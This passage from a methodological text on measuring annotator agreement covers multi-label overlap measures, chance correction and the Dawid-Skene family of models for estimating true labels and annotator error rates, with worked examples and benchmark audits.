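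MASI's factors treat leaving out a label as a milder disagreement than choosing a different one. This is reasonable if the guidelines let annotators decide how many labels to apply, but less so if annotators must mark every emotion present.

### The ceiling on Jaccard overlap

If one annotator gives an item *a* labels and another gives it *b*, where *a* is the smaller number, they can share at most *a* labels and must use at least *b* different labels between them. Jaccard overlap for the item therefore cannot exceed *a* ÷ *b*. When one annotator gives one label and the other gives four, the highest possible score is 0.25 on Jaccard, 0.40 on Dice and 0.17 on MASI, reached when the single label is among the four.

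E and P reach the Jaccard ceiling on every clip, so their average of 0.58 is the highest their set sizes allow. Like the maximum kappa, the ceiling helps to separate disagreement over how many labels to give from disagreement over which ones, but it can't show why E gives more labels.

The ceiling depends on how many labels each annotator gives each item, so a reader needs the individual annotations to compute it. Many papers publish label cardinality, the average number of labels per item, but it can give the wrong ceiling because the average of the per-item ratios can differ from the ratio of the averages. E averages two labels per clip and P averages one, which would suggest a ceiling of 0.50, but they score 0.58. The averages can also overstate the ceiling. If one annotator gives one label to the first item and four to the second, and another gives four and then one, both average 2.5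 labels. That suggests a ceiling of 1, but neither item can score above 0.25.

### Why longer lists overlap more by chance

Measured agreement is lower when annotators assign different numbers of labels, but higher when they both assign many, because their labels are more likely to overlap by chance. If two annotators each pick one of five equally likely labels at random, they agree 20% of the time. If each picks two different labels, the second annotator misses both of the first one's labels with probability 3/5 × 2/4 = 0.30, so they share at least one label 70% of the time.

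Marchal and colleagues studied this effect in simulated datasets of 100 items with five equally likely categories. They set the share of items with two labels at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and the share on which the two annotators had a label in common at 60%, 75% or 90%. They generated 100 datasets for each combination.

Chance agreement was estimated by bootstrapping. For each dataset, a computer repeatedly generated random answers for both annotators, matching how often each annotator used each category and how often each gave two labels. The average overlap between these random answers became the chance term in the usual formula for chance-corrected agreement.

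Chance agreement rose from 0.20 with single labels to 0.70 when every item had two. With ten categories it rose from 0.11 to 0.38. The correction changes the results a great deal:

| Items with a shared label | Labels per item | Categories | Chance agreement | Adjusted agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 1 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.69 |
| 90% | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 75% | 2 | 5 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| 75% | 2 | 10 | 0.38 | 0.60 |

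With five categories, 90% overlap between pairs of labels indicates about as much agreement, after adjusting for chance, as 75% agreement between single labels. When annotators gave every item two labels and overlap was 60%, adjusted agreement was negative. Real labels are seldom equally common, and chance agreement is even higher when a few categories dominate.

Two annotators can easily share at least one label by chance, especially when each chooses several. Jaccard overlap, which divides the number of shared labels by the number of distinct labels either annotator chose, is less sensitive to how many they choose because extra labels also enlarge the denominator. It still rises by chance, however. If two annotators pick at random from five labels, their expected Jaccard overlap is 0.20 when each picks one, 0.30 when each picks two and 0.68 when each picks four. A raw Jaccard overlap of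 0.6 might therefore be good agreement in a dataset where annotators choose one or two of five labels, but worse than chance in one where they choose four.

Marchal and colleagues had two experts label how 884 sentences related to the text before them, using 19 categories and up to two labels per item. Both followed the same instructions, but one gave two labels on 11.4% of items and the other on 65.5%. They shared at least one label on 79% of items, which came to 0.68 after the correction. F1, corrected in the same way, was only 0.50. The experts mostly agreed on one label per item but disagreed about when to add a second and what it should be. The relevant figure is 0.68 for a dataset that will keep only the shared label and 0.50 for one that will publish both labels.

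An older method, augmented kappa, assumes that an annotator who gives two labels is unsure which of them is right. It splits the annotator's vote between the two labels, so two annotators who both answer "sadness and fear" get an observed agreement of only 0.5. This makes sense where every item has one true label, but not for clips that can express both emotions.

### Alpha with a distance between sets

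Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance, and it can weight each disagreement by its size. When answers are sets of labels, the distance between two answers can be one minus their Jaccard or MASI score. Observed disagreement is then the average distance between annotators' sets for the same item, and expected disagreement is the average distance between all pairs of sets in the pool.

For E and P, observed disagreement with the Jaccard distance is 1 − 0.58 = 0.42. Their eight sets form 28 possible pairs, whose average distance is 0.79, so alpha is 1 − 0.417 ÷ 0.789 = 0.47. Alpha is 0.36 with the MASI distance and 0.16 if only identical sets count as agreement.

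Mezzich and colleagues published a kappa based on Jaccard overlap in 1981. Moons and Vandervieren (2023) describe this "proportional overlap" kappa in *Measuring Agreement Among Several Raters Classifying Subjects into One-or-More (Hierarchical) Nominal Categories*, using the example of psychiatrists who may give a patient several diagnoses. It puts average Jaccard overlap into the kappa formula and takes chance overlap from all pairs of answers in the data. With complete data, this is the same calculation as alpha with a Jaccard distance.

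MASI is a common choice of distance. The *THAI Speech Emotion Recognition (THAI-SER) corpus* (2025), for instance, used alpha with MASI because listeners could choose several emotions for one utterance and the number of listeners varied.

Unequal list lengths still limit the agreement score after correcting for chance. P never contradicts E, yet their alpha is at most 0.47 with these set distances. A low alpha for label sets can therefore reflect real conflict, unequal list lengths or both.

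Krippendorff's cut-offs of 0.667 and 0.800 are also a poor guide here. Braylan, Alonso and Lease (2022), in *Measuring Annotator Agreement Generally across Complex Structured, Multi-object, and Free-text Annotation Tasks*, argue that the alpha that indicates usable data varies greatly with the task and the distance. The three alphas for E and P, all calculated from the same eight answers, support this. James also notes that F1 has no standard scale for what counts as good.

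### Agreement label by label

The other approach is to break each set into yes-or-no decisions, one for every label on the list, and calculate agreement for each label separately. For E and P, Cohen's kappa is 1 for anger and joy, 0.5 for sadness, and 0 for disgust, fear and surprise, which P never used. These separate figures give more detail than any single figure for the whole set, and they show a benchmark's users which labels different annotators would probably apply in the same way.

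Dataset builders often want a single number as well. The plain average of the six kappas is 0.42, but the average is undefined if neither annotator uses one of the labels. Pooled kappa instead averages observed agreement and chance agreement separately across labels, then applies the kappa formula once. For E and P this gives 0.53. Moons and Vandervieren cite a 2008 simulation study in which pooled kappa was nearly always closer to the true value than averaged kappa, and they extend pooling to any number of annotators.

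*Multi-Label Agreement* (Menzner and Leidner, 2026) shows that, when chance agreement comes from pooled label rates, such a pooled figure is a weighted average of the per-label coefficients. Each label's weight is 2 × p × (1 − p), where p is the share of answers that include it. A label in half of the answers has a weight of 0.50, and one in 2% of them has a weight of 0.04, so poor agreement on a rare emotion barely affects the pooled figure. The pooled figure is also almost identical to alpha with the Hamming distance, which is the share of labels on the list on which two answers differ. The two figures differ only in the correction for drawing without replacement.

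Both calculations count it as agreement when two annotators leave out the same label. If the list holds only the six emotions E and P used, they differ on four of 24 decisions, so their raw agreement is 83%. With a list of 28 emotions, the same answers would give four differences in 112 decisions, and raw agreement would be 96%.

Whether to count it as agreement when annotators leave out the same label depends on how they chose their labels. Menzner and Leidner contrast two cases. An engineer who goes through an aircraft checklist and leaves the box for a defect unticked has judged that the defect is absent. People who argue over whether an ambiguous drawing shows a rabbit or a duck also agree that it shows no other animal, but that agreement is uninformative. Marchal and colleagues oppose counting omissions in schemes with 40 or more categories, where annotators probably consider only the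 few that seem to fit. The objection also holds for long lists of emotions, unless the interface makes annotators answer yes or no for each one.

Only some chance-corrected coefficients avoid being inflated by labels that nobody uses. Menzner and Leidner give an example in which three annotators marked types of bias in four news sentences, using a list of 31 types, 20 of which went unused. Raw agreement was 0.91, the pooled coefficient was 0.23 and Gwet's AC1 was 0.90. When they removed the unused types, the pooled coefficient stayed at 0.23 and AC1 fell to 0.65. A project could therefore raise its AC1 by adding labels that annotators never use.

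They also give a raw MASI of 0.51 for this example. Passonneau's definition gives 0.33 for the same labels, so MASI values from different software may not be comparable.

An agreement score computed on whole sets of labels can look acceptable even when agreement on individual labels is close to zero. In Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, three copy-editors marked faults in news articles and short answers. For the style faults, alpha with MASI was 0.37, but kappa was only 0.13 for structure (AC1 0.15), 0.11 for coherence (AC1 0.51) and 0.01 for tone (AC1 0.24). Shaib and colleagues place their alphas in a "moderate-to-challenging" band and credit it to Marchal and colleagues, but Marchal and colleagues don't define such a band or use alpha with MASI.

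### The car-features corpus

The choice of measure can also change whether a model seems fit to replace annotators. Ventirozos, Nteka and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Features*, built a dataset from British car advertisements. Annotators saw a phrase from an advert, such as "alloys", and could pick none, one or several matching entries from a list of about 16 features in the manufacturer's catalogue. A language model, Gemini 3.6 Flash, later did the same task.

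| | Exact match | Dice | Kappa per option (95% interval) | Alpha with MASI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two humans | 52.5% | 0.69 | 0.64 (0.55–0.73) | 0.56 (0.46–0.64) |
| Human and model | 67.2% | 0.77 | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) | 0.68 (0.65–0.71) |

Humans agreed with the model about as well as with one another when agreement was measured by kappa, but clearly more when it was measured by alpha. The intervals overlap for kappa but not for alpha.

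The human disagreements suggest why. Two people did the same task in 118 cases, and their answers differed in 56. In 53 of these, according to Ventirozos and colleagues, one person had linked features that the other left unlinked. The answers partly overlapped in 30 of the 53 and had no overlap in the other 23. The paper describes MASI as lenient towards such omissions, but that is true only if the shorter answer contains at least one label. An empty set shares no label with any other set, so MASI treats one label against none as total disagreement. Kappa per option treats the same case as one mismatch in about 16 decisions. The 23 cases therefore lower alpha much more than kappa.

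Exact match gives no credit for partial overlap. If one annotator picks two features and another picks the same two plus a third, they agree on 15 of 16 options, with a Dice overlap of 0.80 and a MASI of 0.44, but their exact match is zero. The extra pick may not reflect a different reading of the advert, because the catalogue sometimes lists one feature under two names. Exact agreement between the model and the human labels was at least 74% on tasks with zero or one link, 34% on those with two or three, and 14% on those with four or more.

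Ventirozos and colleagues acknowledge a further weakness in the comparison. The human figures come from 108 tasks and the model's from 1,301, so the two sets of tasks may differ in difficulty. The researchers conclude only that the model is as reliable as one more human annotator, which is the most the table supports. Comparing the humans and the model on the same 108 tasks would have been more informative than adding a fifth measure.

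### Choosing a figure for a benchmark

The most useful agreement figure for a benchmark's user is often the one that follows the benchmark's scoring rule. If a system earns a point only for reproducing the whole gold set, exact match between annotators shows how well a person would do under the same rule. On the four clips, E would score 25% against P's labels. If the benchmark awards partial credit, Jaccard or F1 gives the equivalent comparison, and a system that scores 0.58 has matched human agreement if two people also reach 0.58. These raw figures are suitable for comparisons within one dataset, but comparing datasets with different label lists or numbers of labels per item requires a correction for chance.

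| Measure | What a user can learn from it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | How often a second annotator would give the same complete answer | Whether the mismatches are small or total |
| Jaccard or F1 | How much two answers have in common on average | How much of the overlap is chance, and how much of the gap comes from list length |
| MASI | The same, with a heavier penalty where each answer has a label of its own | Whether an omission was a judgment that the label does not apply |
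| Alpha with a set distance | How far whole answers agree beyond chance | Which labels cause the trouble, and what value is good enough |
| Kappa or F1 per label | Which labels another annotator would reproduce | Whether annotators agree on combinations, such as sadness with fear |
| Chance-corrected overlap on at least one label | How reliable a single shared label would be | Whether the additional labels are reliable |

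Reporting each annotator's average number of labels per item and the item-by-item Jaccard ceiling (the highest Jaccard score that two annotators' label counts allow) requires no data beyond the individual annotations. A user could then see that E's and P's answers differ only in how many labels they contain.

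## The case for estimating a true label and each annotator's errors

Agreement measures describe how consistent a group of annotators is, but someone who scores a system against a benchmark needs to know how likely each gold label is to be correct. Passonneau and Carpenter argue in *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation* (2014) that high agreement is neither sufficient nor necessary for good labels. It is not sufficient because annotators can make the same mistake.

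To show that it is not necessary, they imagine a task in which one label fits 95% of the items and two annotators are each right 90% of the time. Suppose that the items are online comments and the rare label is "threat". Passonneau and Carpenter put chance-corrected agreement at −0.05, but they get this figure by treating 90% accuracy as 90% agreement. If the annotators err independently, and equally often on both labels, they agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the comments and kappa is 0.25. Few projects would accept labels with a kappa that low, yet most of these labels are almost certainly correct:

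| The two answers | Share of comments | Probability that the comment is a threat |
|---|---|---|
| Both "no threat" | 77% | under 0.1% |
| One of each | 18% | 5% |
| Both "threat" | 5% | 81% |

Unlike kappa, which is one figure for the whole dataset, the table shows which comments have labels a user can rely on and which need to be checked again.

Filling in the table requires knowing how common threats are and how often each annotator mislabels each kind of comment. Without an answer key, both are unknown, but the Dawid-Skene model estimates them from the annotators' labels alone.

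### How the model works

Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, were interested in errors in patient records, where nobody knows the patient's "true" response. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes Dawid and Skene's data. Five anaesthetists read standard forms about 45 patients and rated each patient's health before surgery on a scale from 1 to 4. One of them did this three times, several weeks apart, so every patient has seven ratings.

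The model assumes that each label arises in two steps. First, the item gets a true class, with probabilities given by the class frequencies. Then each annotator gives a label that depends on the true class and on that annotator's habits. A confusion matrix describes these habits, with a row for each true class and a column for each possible label. When Pullin and colleagues fitted the model to the 1979 data, the first anaesthetist's row for class 1 was 0.86, 0.10, 0.02 and 0.02. This anaesthetist rated patients truly in class 1 correctly 86% of the time and, when wrong, usually chose class 2.

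If the class frequencies and confusion matrices are known, Bayes's rule gives the probability that an item truly belongs to each class. In Passonneau and Carpenter's two-class example, 20% of items belong to class 1 and 80% to class 2. Annotators 1 and 2 label an item class 1, and annotator 3 labels it class 2.

| Annotator | Label given | Probability of that label if the truth is class 1 | If the truth is class 2 |
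|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | class 1 | 0.75 | 0.40 |
| 2 | class 1 | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| 3 | class 2 | 0.10 | 0.80 |

Multiplying each class's frequency by the entries in its column gives 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.10 = 0.00975 for class 1 and 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.0768 for class 2. The probability of class 1 is 0.00975 ÷ (0.00975 + 0.0768) = 0.11, although two of the three annotators chose it. This is partly because class 1 is rare, but if the classes were equally common, its probability would be 0.34 and class 2 would still be more likely.

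A vote that gives each annotator a single weight can't reproduce this calculation in general, because one of an annotator's labels may be stronger evidence than another. Pullin and colleagues give the example of five dentists who checked X-rays for decay. According to the fitted model, four were very good at recognising healthy teeth but less good at spotting decay, and the fifth was the other way round. If only the fifth dentist reports decay, that is weak evidence of it, but if the fifth dentist calls a tooth healthy, it probably is.

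### Estimating the labels and the errors together

The difficulty is that estimating the annotators' error rates requires the true labels, and estimating the true labels requires the error rates. Dawid and Skene look for the class frequencies and confusion matrices that make the observed labels most probable. Write πₖ for the frequency of class k, yᵢⱼ for the label that annotator j gave item i, and θⱼ(k, l) for the probability that annotator j gives label l to an item of class k. The likelihood is then

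likelihood = ∏ᵢ ∑ₖ πₖ × ∏ⱼ θⱼ(k, yᵢⱼ)

For each class an item might belong to, the formula multiplies the probabilities of the labels the item received. It adds these products over the classes, then multiplies the sums across items. If an annotator skipped an item, the formula omits the factor for that label. According to the user's guide to Stan, a language for statistical models, the 1979 paper derives the same expression.

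No simple formula gives the best values, so Dawid and Skene find them with expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between two steps. The procedure has to start from a first guess at the true labels, often the majority vote.

The maximisation step treats the current guess as correct and re-estimates the class frequencies and each annotator's error rates. It sets the frequency of a class to the average probability of that class over all items. It sets θⱼ(k, l) to the share of class-k items that annotator j labelled l, counting an item with a 70% probability of belonging to class k as 0.7 of an item.

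The expectation step then uses the new frequencies and confusion matrices in Bayes's rule to compute each item's posterior, the probability of each class given all of the item's labels. These posteriors become the next guess, and the two steps repeat until the likelihood stops rising.

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". No round of EM lowers the likelihood, but EM can stop at a local maximum, so the first guess matters. Ghosh, Divaaniaazar and colleagues (2026), in *Label Curation Using Agentic AI*, start by assuming that every annotator is right a fixed percentage of the time, with the errors spread evenly over the other labels.

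### Five items and a perfect annotator

An invented example shows how the procedure can go wrong. Three annotators label each of five items as 1 or 0. Their votes on the five items are 111, 110, 000, 001 and 010, so the majority labels are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. All three annotators agree only on the first and third items.

The maximisation step takes the majority labels as the truth. Class 1 then has a frequency of 2/5, and the annotators' rates are:

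| Annotator | Says 1 when the class is 1 | Says 0 when the class is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| 2 | 2/2 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |

Annotator 1 sided with the majority every time, so their estimated error rate is zero. In the expectation step, the product for the item with votes 110 is 0.4 × 1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.2 for class 1. For class 0 it is zero, because annotator 1 is estimated never to label a class-0 item 1. The posterior for class 1 is therefore 1. The same happens on every item, since annotator 1's vote always rules out one of the classes. All five posteriors are 0 or 1, and the next round changes nothing. The procedure stops after one round, leaving no uncertainty about three items on which the annotators disagreed.

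The data don't justify that certainty. If EM starts from annotator 2's labels, it instead estimates that annotator 2 makes no errors and assigns the last item to class 1 with probability 1. The likelihood is equal in both cases, so the fifteen votes give no reason to prefer either answer.

The usual remedy is smoothing, which adds imaginary labels to each confusion matrix before calculating the rates. With one imaginary label in each cell, annotator 1's rate of saying 1 for class 1 falls from 2/2 to 3/4, and the rate of saying 0 for class 0 falls from 3/3 to 4/5. Every probability is now above zero, so a single vote can no longer decide an item.

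| Votes | Probability of class 1, no smoothing | Smoothed, after one round | Smoothed, after three rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 111 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 110 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| 000 | 0 | 0.07 | 0.18 |
| 001 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| 010 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.37 |

The smoothed figures look more reasonable, but with only five items they depend heavily on the amount of smoothing. Adding one imaginary label per cell gives each annotator four, almost as many as the five real ones, which is why the probabilities keep moving towards the middle. With a hundredth of a label per cell, the disputed item 110 would still get 0.998 after the first round. The amount of smoothing matters much less when every annotator has labelled many items of every class.

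The same problem can arise in the rare classes of larger datasets. Pullin and colleagues note that EM often produces probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, as it did in the 1979 paper. They recommend a Bayesian fit, which averages over many plausible sets of confusion matrices instead of choosing the single best one. Their default settings add about eight imaginary labels to each row of a matrix, 60% of them correct. On the anaesthetists' data, the single best fit led to the same broad conclusions as the Bayesian fit, but with more certainty than the data justified. Even the Bayesian fit gave one class a probability close to 1 for 40 of the 45 patients. For one of the others, it gave a 40% probability to class 1 and 60% to class 2.

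### What the model assumes

A Bayesian fit allows for uncertainty about the error rates, but it still relies on the model's assumptions, including that every item has a single true class. Passonneau and Carpenter applied the model to labels from people who chose which meaning in WordNet, an electronic dictionary, a word had in a given sentence. For the noun "date", the model gave 97% of the 959 sentences a label with a probability of at least 0.99. These included 173 sentences assigned to the fourth sense on the list, a sense that WordNet's editors later removed. A high posterior means that one of the available labels explains the votes much better than the others do, so it is not evidence that the list of labels makes sense.

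The model also assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true class is known. It therefore multiplies the probabilities of their labels, and the resulting odds quickly become extreme. Suppose that 25 annotators, each right 70% of the time, choose between two equally common classes and split 15 to 10. The odds in favour of the majority label are (0.7 ÷ 0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so its posterior probability is 0.986. If the same cue misled several of the fifteen, their votes are weaker evidence than independent votes would be, but the model still counts each one in full.

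The dentists' ratings show how shared errors could make the model's estimates wrong. On 789 teeth, the fifth dentist reported decay and the other four did not. The model attributes most of these reports to overdiagnosis by the fifth dentist. But if X-rays show early decay only faintly and the other four tend to miss it, the fifth could be right about many of those teeth. The ratings would look the same either way, and only a direct examination of the teeth could show which dentists were right.

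Annotators' errors are also linked when some items within a class are harder than others, which the basic model does not allow for. Passonneau and Carpenter mention a project in which annotators marking names in text tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names. If three annotators label items from two equally common classes, and each is right 95% of the time on half of the items and 55% of the time on the other half, their true accuracy is 75%. The Dawid-Skene model, fitted to many such labels, would estimate it at 82%, because it attributes all of the agreement on easy items to skill.

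| Votes | Probability that the majority is right, according to the model | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|
| Three to none | 99% | 92% |
| Two to one | 82% | 61% |

With three annotators and two classes, the model has as many parameters as the data have independent voting-pattern frequencies. In this example, it would reproduce the frequency of every voting pattern exactly, so no check of its fit could reveal the error.

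Finally, the annotators have to be right more often than wrong. Swapping the names of the two classes throughout and rearranging the confusion matrices to match leaves the likelihood unchanged. Starting from the majority vote leads EM to the version in which the annotators are mostly right. Individual exceptions do no harm. An annotator who labels at random has a confusion matrix with identical rows, so that person's labels have no effect on the estimated truth. One who always gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question is as informative as one who is always right. But as Passonneau and Carpenter acknowledge, the model can't recover the truth if too many annotators are systematically wrong.

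### Item difficulty, guessing and expert labels

Later models change one or more of these assumptions. GLAD, from 2009, adds item difficulty. In its basic form, the probability of a correct label is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−αβ))

where α is the annotator's ability and β is the item's easiness. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, but only 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. Disagreement over a hard item therefore does less damage to the annotators' estimated abilities. In exchange, GLAD gives up the confusion matrix. It has one ability per annotator and can't represent someone who, like the fifth dentist, is good at recognising one class and poor at another.

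In MACE, a model from 2013, an annotator either makes an informed judgment and gives the true label or guesses. As Artstein describes it, each annotator has a trustworthiness score, which is the probability of an informed judgment, and a set of probabilities for the labels they give when guessing. Suppose that annotator C from the film-clip example makes an informed judgment 60% of the time and otherwise says "neutral" nine times out of ten and "joy" once. C then labels joyful clips "neutral" 36% of the time and labels neutral clips correctly 96% of the time. MACE therefore describes a conservative annotator well, but it can't represent someone who confuses fear with surprise and nothing else, because the probabilities it assigns to guesses don't depend on the true class.

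With seven emotions, a full confusion matrix has 7 × 6 = 42 free parameters per annotator, while MACE has seven. Pullin and colleagues describe another version with fewer parameters, which keeps a separate accuracy for each class but treats all errors within a class as equally likely. On the anaesthetists' data, the full model made clearly better predictions for held-out patients, although the text of their paper mistakenly says the simpler model did better. The full model's advantage makes sense because most of the anaesthetists' errors were one step on the scale, and the simpler model treats a three-step error as just as likely. Pullin and colleagues also describe a hierarchical version, which Paun and colleagues tested in 2018. It initially assumes that someone who has labelled only a few items has error rates typical of the group, and this generally improved predictions.

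None of these changes can expose a mistake that nearly all the annotators share, because the model needs information from outside the group to detect it. *A Hierarchical Bayesian Model of Crowdsourced Relevance Coding* (Carpenter, 2011) extended the Dawid-Skene model to use known gold labels for some of the items. The true class of these items stays fixed in every round, so the annotators' answers to them show the annotators' error rates directly.

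In the five-item example, one anchor can change the result. If an expert establishes that the item with votes 010 belongs to class 1, then annotator 1 has made an error, annotator 2 appears perfect, and the two solutions are no longer equally likely. This change also shows that the estimates were fragile, because annotator 2's apparent perfection is no better supported than annotator 1's was before the anchor was added.

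Anchors, the items labelled by experts, help most when they are a random sample of the dataset. If experts label only clear cases, the model will overestimate the annotators' accuracy on the rest. The experts must also be more reliable than the annotators, because the model treats expert labels as certain and counts every expert mistake as an error by the annotators who got the item right.

### Does it beat majority voting?

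Passonneau and Carpenter's word-sense project was a large early test. Trained college students had labelled about 1,000 sentences for each of 116 words, and alpha was below 0.50 for 20 of the 45 words chosen for the comparison. Passonneau and Carpenter then collected 20 to 25 crowdworker labels per sentence for those 45 words and fitted the model. For 42 of the words, at least 80% of the estimated labels had a probability above 0.99. The verb "help" had an alpha of only 0.26 among the students, but 81% of its estimated labels had a probability above 0.99. The crowdsourced labels also cost less, at $0.33 per gold label compared with $0.70.

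The result shows that many annotators can together produce a confident estimate even when agreement between individuals is low. It is less clear whether the estimates were correct, because no answer key existed. Artstein doubts that they were as good as trained annotators' labels. He observes that the case for the model rested mainly on the students' labels being closer to the crowd's most popular answer than to the model's, and on the belief that the model's answer is better than the popular one. But the students' labels could also be closer to the popular answer because the model had moved some labels away from the truth. Artstein does count the model's confidence scores as a real advantage, since the students' labels had none.

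Datasets with trusted labels allow a direct comparison of methods for combining annotations. Ghosh and colleagues had AI models annotate images and videos from four such datasets, then combined the models' answers in two ways, by majority vote and by an EM procedure based on the Dawid-Skene model.

| Dataset | Annotators | Classes | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
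| Kinetics-400 (actions in video) | 7 | 60 | 92.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet-ReaL (objects) | 4 | 50 | 78.6% | 83.1% |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 4 | 101 | 76.9% | 82.7% |
| CUB-200 (birds) | 4 | 17 | 85.8% | 91.5% |

The gains of four to six points on the three image datasets are substantial, but some of the improvement may come from ties, which are common with four annotators and which a majority vote can't resolve sensibly. The gain was smallest on the videos, where seven annotators voted. For bird species, Ghosh and colleagues simulated one of the four annotators and set it to be right 60% of the time, which gave the model a weak annotator to discount. The model also had lower precision than majority voting on three of the four datasets, by as much as four points on Food-101. Its advantage was in overall accuracy and in finding more of each class's items, so a user who mainly wants to avoid wrongly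 assigned labels might still prefer majority voting.

Zverev, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) used the Dawid-Skene model to build VGGSounder, a relabelled set of 15,446 ten-second video clips from an older benchmark. That benchmark had given each clip one of 309 labels, even when several applied. Crowdworkers saw about 30 suggested labels per clip and marked whether each one was audible, visible or both. In-house experts also supplied many labels, and the team used the model to merge them all. Weighting annotators unequally should help with such a mixed pool.

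Zverev and colleagues also had four experts label 417 clips, merged those labels by majority vote, and hid two of the clips in each batch of 20 that a worker received. They rejected a batch if the worker's F1 score on a hidden clip was below 25%. This low threshold mostly catches careless work. The 417 clips would make good anchors for the model or, if kept out of the fitting, a good test of the merged labels. Comparing the model's labels with a majority vote on those clips would show what the model contributed to the benchmark.

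Estimating true labels and annotators' errors is harder with small datasets. In *AGORA*, Ahn (2026) studied evaluation sets in which five AI models rate the quality of texts and human ratings serve as the reference. Each method, including Ahn's own, also called AGORA, combined the five ratings into one score per text without using the human ratings. The figures below are rank correlations between these scores and the human ratings, where 1 means identical rankings.

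| Texts rated | Plain average | Dawid-Skene | GLAD | MACE | AGORA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, all 1,600 | 0.521 | 0.555 | 0.545 | 0.533 | 0.556 |
| Summaries, 50 of them | 0.526 | 0.529 | 0.543 | 0.546 | 0.550 |
| Dialogue, all 360 | 0.672 | 0.695 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.705 |
| Dialogue, 50 of them | 0.668 | 0.678 | 0.680 | 0.682 | 0.696 |
| Translation, all 19,725 | 0.416 | 0.423 | 0.419 | 0.418 | 0.426 |
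| Translation, 50 of them | 0.402 | 0.399 | 0.405 | 0.404 | 0.409 |

On the full datasets, the Dawid-Skene model beat the plain average every time and also beat GLAD and MACE. With 50 items, it lost most of its advantage and did slightly worse than the plain average on translation. Ahn repeated the test with 30 random groups of five AI judges, and at 50 items the Dawid-Skene model scored below the plain average on all three benchmarks: 0.501 against 0.510 on summaries, 0.703 against 0.715 on dialogue and 0.423 against 0.442 on translation.

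The number of unknowns explains this. On a five-point scale, each judge's confusion matrix has 20 free entries, so five judges have 100. Fifty items provide only 250 ratings for estimating them, and many cells will be almost empty. AGORA places all items on a single scale of quality. It gives each judge one number for how closely their ratings follow that scale and four thresholds for how they use the five points. That makes 25 numbers for the five judges, and every item helps to estimate each of them. The comparison somewhat favours AGORA, because the Dawid-Skene model ignores the order of the ratings and treats a 4 given to a 5-point text as no closer than a 1. With unordered labels such as emotions, AGORA's thresholds would have no meaning, and MACE would be a more natural choice for a small dataset.

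Ahn found a way to predict when weighting annotators will help, based on how well each judge's ratings correlate, on average, with the other judges' ratings. The more this correlation varied from judge to judge, the more AGORA gained over the plain average. This fits an observation by Paun and colleagues, which Ahn cites, that the various models perform about equally well when the annotators are comparably reliable, so that more elaborate methods gain little over a vote.

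### Confidence scores as an audit of EmoS

The model can also help identify which gold labels to trust. Guo and colleagues used it to audit EmoS, the emotion benchmark. For the basic-emotion labels of the 4,403 Chinese clips, they took the posterior probability of the most likely emotion as a confidence score. They rated clips high quality if the score was at least 0.9 or all three annotators agreed. They rated the remaining clips medium if the score was from 0.8 to 0.9, and low otherwise.

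| | First 2,499 clips | Other 1,904 clips | All 4,403 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality | 1,702 (68%) | 1,670 (88%) | 3,372 (77%) |
| Medium | 496 | 122 | 618 |
| Low | 301 | 112 | 413 |
| All three annotators agreed | 1,097 (44%) | 904 (47%) | 2,001 (45%) |
| Two agreed | 1,119 | 917 | 2,036 |
| Three different answers | 283 | 83 | 366 |

The annotators all agreed on only 2,001 clips, so they disagreed on at least 1,371 of the 3,372 high-quality clips. The benchmark's main scores, which come from high-confidence clips, may therefore depend partly on disputed labels.

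A clip can reasonably get a high score even when its annotators disagree. Suppose that seven emotions are equally common, and that three annotators are each right 70% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the other six emotions. If two of them say "joy" and one says "neutral", the posterior for joy is 0.91, because two people are unlikely to make the same one of six possible mistakes by accident. Real errors are not spread evenly, however. Guo and colleagues mention that the boundary between sadness and neutral is blurred, and two annotators can easily make the same mistake there. A confusion matrix can represent a frequent mix-up of this kind, but not that it is far more likely on some clips than on others.

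The high-quality share differs between the two parts of the data, which is a reason for caution. It is 68% in the first part and 88% in the second, although the different trios of annotators who labelled them were unanimous almost equally often, on 44% and 47% of clips. Of the clips with any disagreement, at least 43% are rated high-quality in the first part and at least 77% in the second. Some of the gap arises because the second trio gave three different answers less often. The model may also have correctly estimated that some of the second trio were more accurate, or it may have given one of them too much weight, as it did with annotator 1 in the five-item example. Publishing the six confusion matrices would help to distinguish these explanations. A row with a 1 on the diagonal would be a warning sign, especially for an emotion as rare as surprise (about 3% of clips).

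Guo and colleagues could also check the model's fit by generating artificial datasets from the fitted model and comparing them with the real one, as Pullin and colleagues recommend. With three annotators and seven emotions, there are 343 possible combinations of answers and only 132 adjustable numbers, so the check could reveal a poor fit, unlike in the two-class example. Pullin and colleagues illustrate the method by comparing the share of ratings in one class, which the model is likely to match whether or not its assumptions hold. The number of clips on which annotators 1 and 2 both said "neutral" and annotator 3 said "sadness" would be a better test of whether errors are independent.

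Even if the model fits well, a score of 0.9 may not mean that the label is right nine times out of ten. To check, researchers could draw perhaps 200 disputed clips at random from the top tier in each part of the data. Judges who have seen neither the labels nor the scores would then determine the emotion, using evidence that the annotators lacked, such as the rest of the scene. If the judges confirmed about 90% or more of the gold labels, the tier's name would be justified. With 200 clips, the margin of error around 90% is about four percentage points, which is precise enough to distinguish 90% from 80%. The sample should include extra clips on which the model chose one annotator's label over that of the other two, because a majority vote would not have produced those labels.

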